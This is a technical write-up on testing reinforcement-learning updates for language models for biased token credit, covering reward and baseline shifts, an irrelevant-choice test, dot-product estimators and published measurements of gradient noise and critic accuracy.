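With about 100 answers, the push of 0.05 from even spreading equals two standard errors. A test of that size would still miss the bias about half the time, because the measured average falls below the true one as often as above it. Detecting the bias four times out of five takes about 200 answers.

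The correct update is unknown for most weights in a real model, so the tester can compute an unbiased update from the same answers and check whether the difference between its average and that of the update being tested shrinks toward zero as more answers are added. The error can level off even when credit is not misplaced, because extra answers to the same prompts don't reduce the variation between prompts. The test therefore needs either more prompts or a fixed set of prompts that defines the target.

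### Shifting the rewards or the baseline

The reward-offset test adds a constant to every reward, which leaves the true gradient unchanged. With a single final reward and no baseline, adding 1 makes the push on θ five times as variable but leaves its average at zero. With even spreading, adding 1 raises the average push toward filler from 0.05 to 0.15. If both updates are computed from the same answers, this difference of 0.10 reaches two standard errors at 49 answers, whereas separate batches would need about 150 answers each.

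Centering cancels the offset, because GRPO's group average rises by the same constant. Schwab notes that the same happens when the baseline is a whole-batch average. For losses divided by answer length, the tester can instead shift the baseline by subtracting a constant from each advantage after centering. In the worked example, raising the baseline by 1 adds 0.10 to the push toward filler, a change that reaches two standard errors after nine answers. The change equals minus the constant times the average length-weighted score. It doesn't depend on the rewards, so the test works even on ungraded answers.

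If a trainer samples one answer per prompt and uses a batch average, giving each prompt a different offset also reveals the effect of the length divisor. Schwab's formula implies that the update then favors shorter answers on prompts with larger offsets, although the true gradient has not changed.

If the method uses a critic, the result of adding a constant to the rewards depends on whether the tester retrains the critic. With λ = 0.95 and a critic that always predicts 1/2, adding 1 to the rewards changes the average push from zero to −0.084. A critic retrained on the new rewards would include the added constant in its predictions, so the test would miss the problem.

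### Adding a choice that the reward ignores

The irrelevant-choice test gives the model a choice that cannot affect the reward and measures how strongly training pushes the model toward either option. With an unbiased method, the average push is zero, whatever came before the choice. On mathematics problems, for example, the model could write its result and then either stop or add a fixed sentence, while the checker reads only the result. An opening such as "I think" would suit this test poorly because it can change the answer that follows.

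The tester should measure the push toward filler separately after good and bad beginnings, since opposite biases can cancel. The table gives the average push in the worked example. The last two columns give that average after raising all rewards by 1 and after raising the baseline by 1.

| Method | Overall | After a right first token | After a wrong first token | Rewards + 1 | Baseline + 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
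| Final reward, baseline 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even spreading | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Loss divided by length, group average | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.10 |
| λ = 0.95, critic stuck at 1/2 | 0 | −0.042 | +0.042 | −0.084 | 0 |
| Baseline that predicts reward from finished length | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The length divisor and the stuck critic both pass when the measurement covers whole responses, but fail when the beginnings of responses are measured separately. Neither shift reveals the bias of the baseline that predicts reward from length, because that bias is the same before and after the shift.

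The test can detect a bias only if the irrelevant choice is one that the bias affects. Two wordings of equal length can't reveal a length bias. If both options are equally likely, the test can't detect Advantage Reweighting's bias toward common tokens, so it should also include choices where one option is much more likely. Clipping has no effect until the model differs from the one that generated the answers, so a test on a frozen model misses it. Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards also passes the test, since it mainly changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. In a real network, updates to other tokens also change the probabilities of the options, so the tester should record the effect of the choice's own token separately from the total change.

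### Does the update raise expected reward?

A small step along the average update raises expected reward if the dot product of that update and the true gradient is positive. Schwab gives an unbiased estimate of this product for length-divided updates, using one answer to each of n prompts. For three different answers i, j and k, it takes

R_i · (R_j − R_k) · (1/T_j) · (S_i · S_j)

where S is the sum of an answer's token scores, and averages over all ordered triples. Answer i estimates the true gradient, answer j estimates the update, and answer k supplies the baseline. The three are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. In practice a few running totals give the same number without a loop over triples.

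The obvious shortcut is to estimate the gradient and the update from the whole batch and multiply them. Some terms then pair an answer with itself, and S_i · S_i is a squared length, which is never negative. These terms push the estimate upward. In Schwab's example with three possible answers, where dividing by length lowers the success rate, the true product is −0.00031. The shortcut's average is

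((n−1)/n²) · [ 0.0151 − 0.00031 · (n−1) ]

which is positive for every batch size from 2 to 49. On average, the shortcut therefore indicates that a harmful update is helpful.

The unbiased estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Schwab calculated the following figures exactly for the same example, where the correct sign is negative.

| Answers | Standard deviation of the unbiased estimate, as a multiple of the true size | Chance that it is negative | Chance that the shortcut is negative |
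| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 90.6 | 5% | 0% |
| 8 | 15.7 | 22% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.3 | 75% | 61% |
| 128 | 1.2 | 86% | 79% |
| 512 | 0.5 | 95% | 94% |

With three answers, the unbiased estimate is usually exactly zero, because all three are right in 73% of batches. Schwab also derives a confidence interval that holds without assuming a shape for the noise. With 512 answers, it extends 0.304 on either side of the estimate, nearly 1,000 times the size of the quantity being estimated. The effect in this example is tiny, and a larger one would be easier to detect, but Schwab did not test the statistic on a language model.

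The sign of the dot product also doesn't show whether an update reinforces filler that leaves the reward unchanged. In the worked example, the average update under even spreading has a dot product of 0.0625 with the true gradient, the same as an unbiased update, because the extra push toward filler is at right angles to the true gradient.

### Measurements of gradient noise and alignment

*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* gives the expected squared error of the leave-one-out update for B prompts with k answers each:

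c₁/B + c₂/(Bk) + c₃/(Bk(k−1))

Here c₁ is the variation of the true gradient between prompts, c₂ is the noise from sampling answers, and c₃ is the extra noise from estimating the baseline with the other answers. To measure them, the researchers sampled 3,200 answers to each of 3,200 prompts from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and computed gradients for its last four layers. Based on the ratios of c₁, c₂ and c₃, with 16 answers per prompt, differences between prompts make up about 5% of the squared error on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and about 67% on converting numbers between bases. Sampling more answers to the same prompts would therefore remove most of the error on GSM8K but at most a third of it on base conversion.

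*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that, for the same total number of answers, sampling eight answers per prompt consistently gave higher gradient variance than sampling one. Both conditions used baselines from separate answers, so baseline quality does not explain the difference.

Reusing samples also distorts these measurements. Computing one gradient per prompt from 16 answers and using the spread of those gradients as c₁ would give a result about 22 times too large on GSM8K, because the spread includes sampling noise as well as differences between prompts. Subtracting the expected excess makes the estimate correct on average, but a given estimate can then be zero or negative.

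*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much gradients vary across batches and finds that a baseline consistently reduces this variance for the paper's own method. To compare methods with different objectives, it divides the variance by the squared length of the average update. A biased method can look better on this ratio, because a consistent push in the wrong direction can lengthen the average update and so lower the ratio. In the worked example, the ratio under even spreading is 1.94, but it would be slightly higher, at 2.02, with the same variance and no push toward filler.

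Li and colleagues introduced the Optimal Token Baseline and tracked gradient variance throughout training. It rose sharply under GRPO around the time training collapsed, but stayed low under their method. However, they estimated the variance with the same logit formula that sets the weights in their baseline, so the measurement favors their method, which is designed to make that quantity small. Low variance also doesn't rule out lost signal, since their method's variance and update are both zero when there is only one answer per prompt.

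Alignment between gradients takes many samples to measure. *GradAlign* (2026) computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of training problems and those of a validation set, then repeated the calculation with new answers. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was only 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128, and 0.79 with 512. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the measurement is repeatable, and a biased gradient can be as repeatable as an unbiased one.

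### Checking token credit against extra continuations

The most direct way to check a token's credit is to restart the model from before and after the token and compare how often it succeeds. But if the credit doesn't match the change in success rate in a single answer, that isn't evidence of bias, because accidental credit to filler can cancel out over many answers.

*VinePPO* (2024) ran this check on PPO's critic, using a 7-billion-parameter math model and measuring the success rate at each reasoning step from 256 continuations. At its best, the critic came within 0.05 of the measured rate about 65% of the time. Given five possible next steps sampled from the same point, it picked the best one at close to chance for most of training. Its explained variance was still between 0.7 and 0.9, which a critic could achieve largely by predicting which problems are hard. When the true success rate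 is one half, the measured rate is off by more than 0.05 about 11% of the time, so even a perfect critic would not always come within 0.05 of it.

VinePPO replaces the critic's estimates with the average return of a few new continuations sampled from each step. The advantages are unbiased for any number of continuations, so changing the number tests the effect of noise alone, apart from any effect of clipping. Accuracy improved consistently as the number rose from one to three to nine.

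*TPPO* tested whether a critic can tell if expected reward rises or falls between points in an answer. It measured the direction by sampling 128 continuations at each of nine points per answer from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and comparing neighboring points. The ordinary critic agreed with the measured direction 50.3% of the time after 100 updates and 45.9% after 500. These runs used λ = 1, so the critic's errors added only noise to the policy gradient.

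TPPO's critic did better by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points over the last four checkpoints. Its advantages also had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often, but that gain may have little to do with identifying which tokens mattered. With rewards of 0 and 1, the sign depends only on whether the answer is right, as long as the critic's predictions stay strictly between 0 and 1. Unlike the ordinary critic, TPPO's has this limit built in.

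*ForkGRPO* (2026) tested how many continuations are needed to reliably estimate the sign of a change in value in diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing it strictly from left to right. The estimated sign matched a reference based on 32 continuations 74.4% of the time with two continuations, 92.3% with eight and 94.8% with 16. These rates are probably too high, because the smaller samples came from the same 32 continuations as the reference.

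Repeating a measurement exactly can change the result. On GSM8K problems, *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) estimated the credit for a token the model had chosen by comparing continuations after it with continuations after its closest alternative. The sign of the credit, counting zero as a separate sign, differed between two identical batches of requests with the same random seeds in 9–23% of cases. Feeding the text back in as a new prompt, which is the usual procedure, raised that rate by another 14 to 28 percentage points. The differences came from rounding, which depends on how the software groups its calculations, and they disappeared with software that fixes the order of those calculations.

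Most of the changes were small, and they roughly averaged out, so tests that average over many tokens are fairly safe. Picking out individual tokens is riskier. Matteson's main set-up used four continuations for each option and selected tokens with a measured effect of at least 0.5, to imitate earlier methods. If the model succeeds half the time whichever token it writes, this rule would select a filler token with no effect about 29% of the time by chance.
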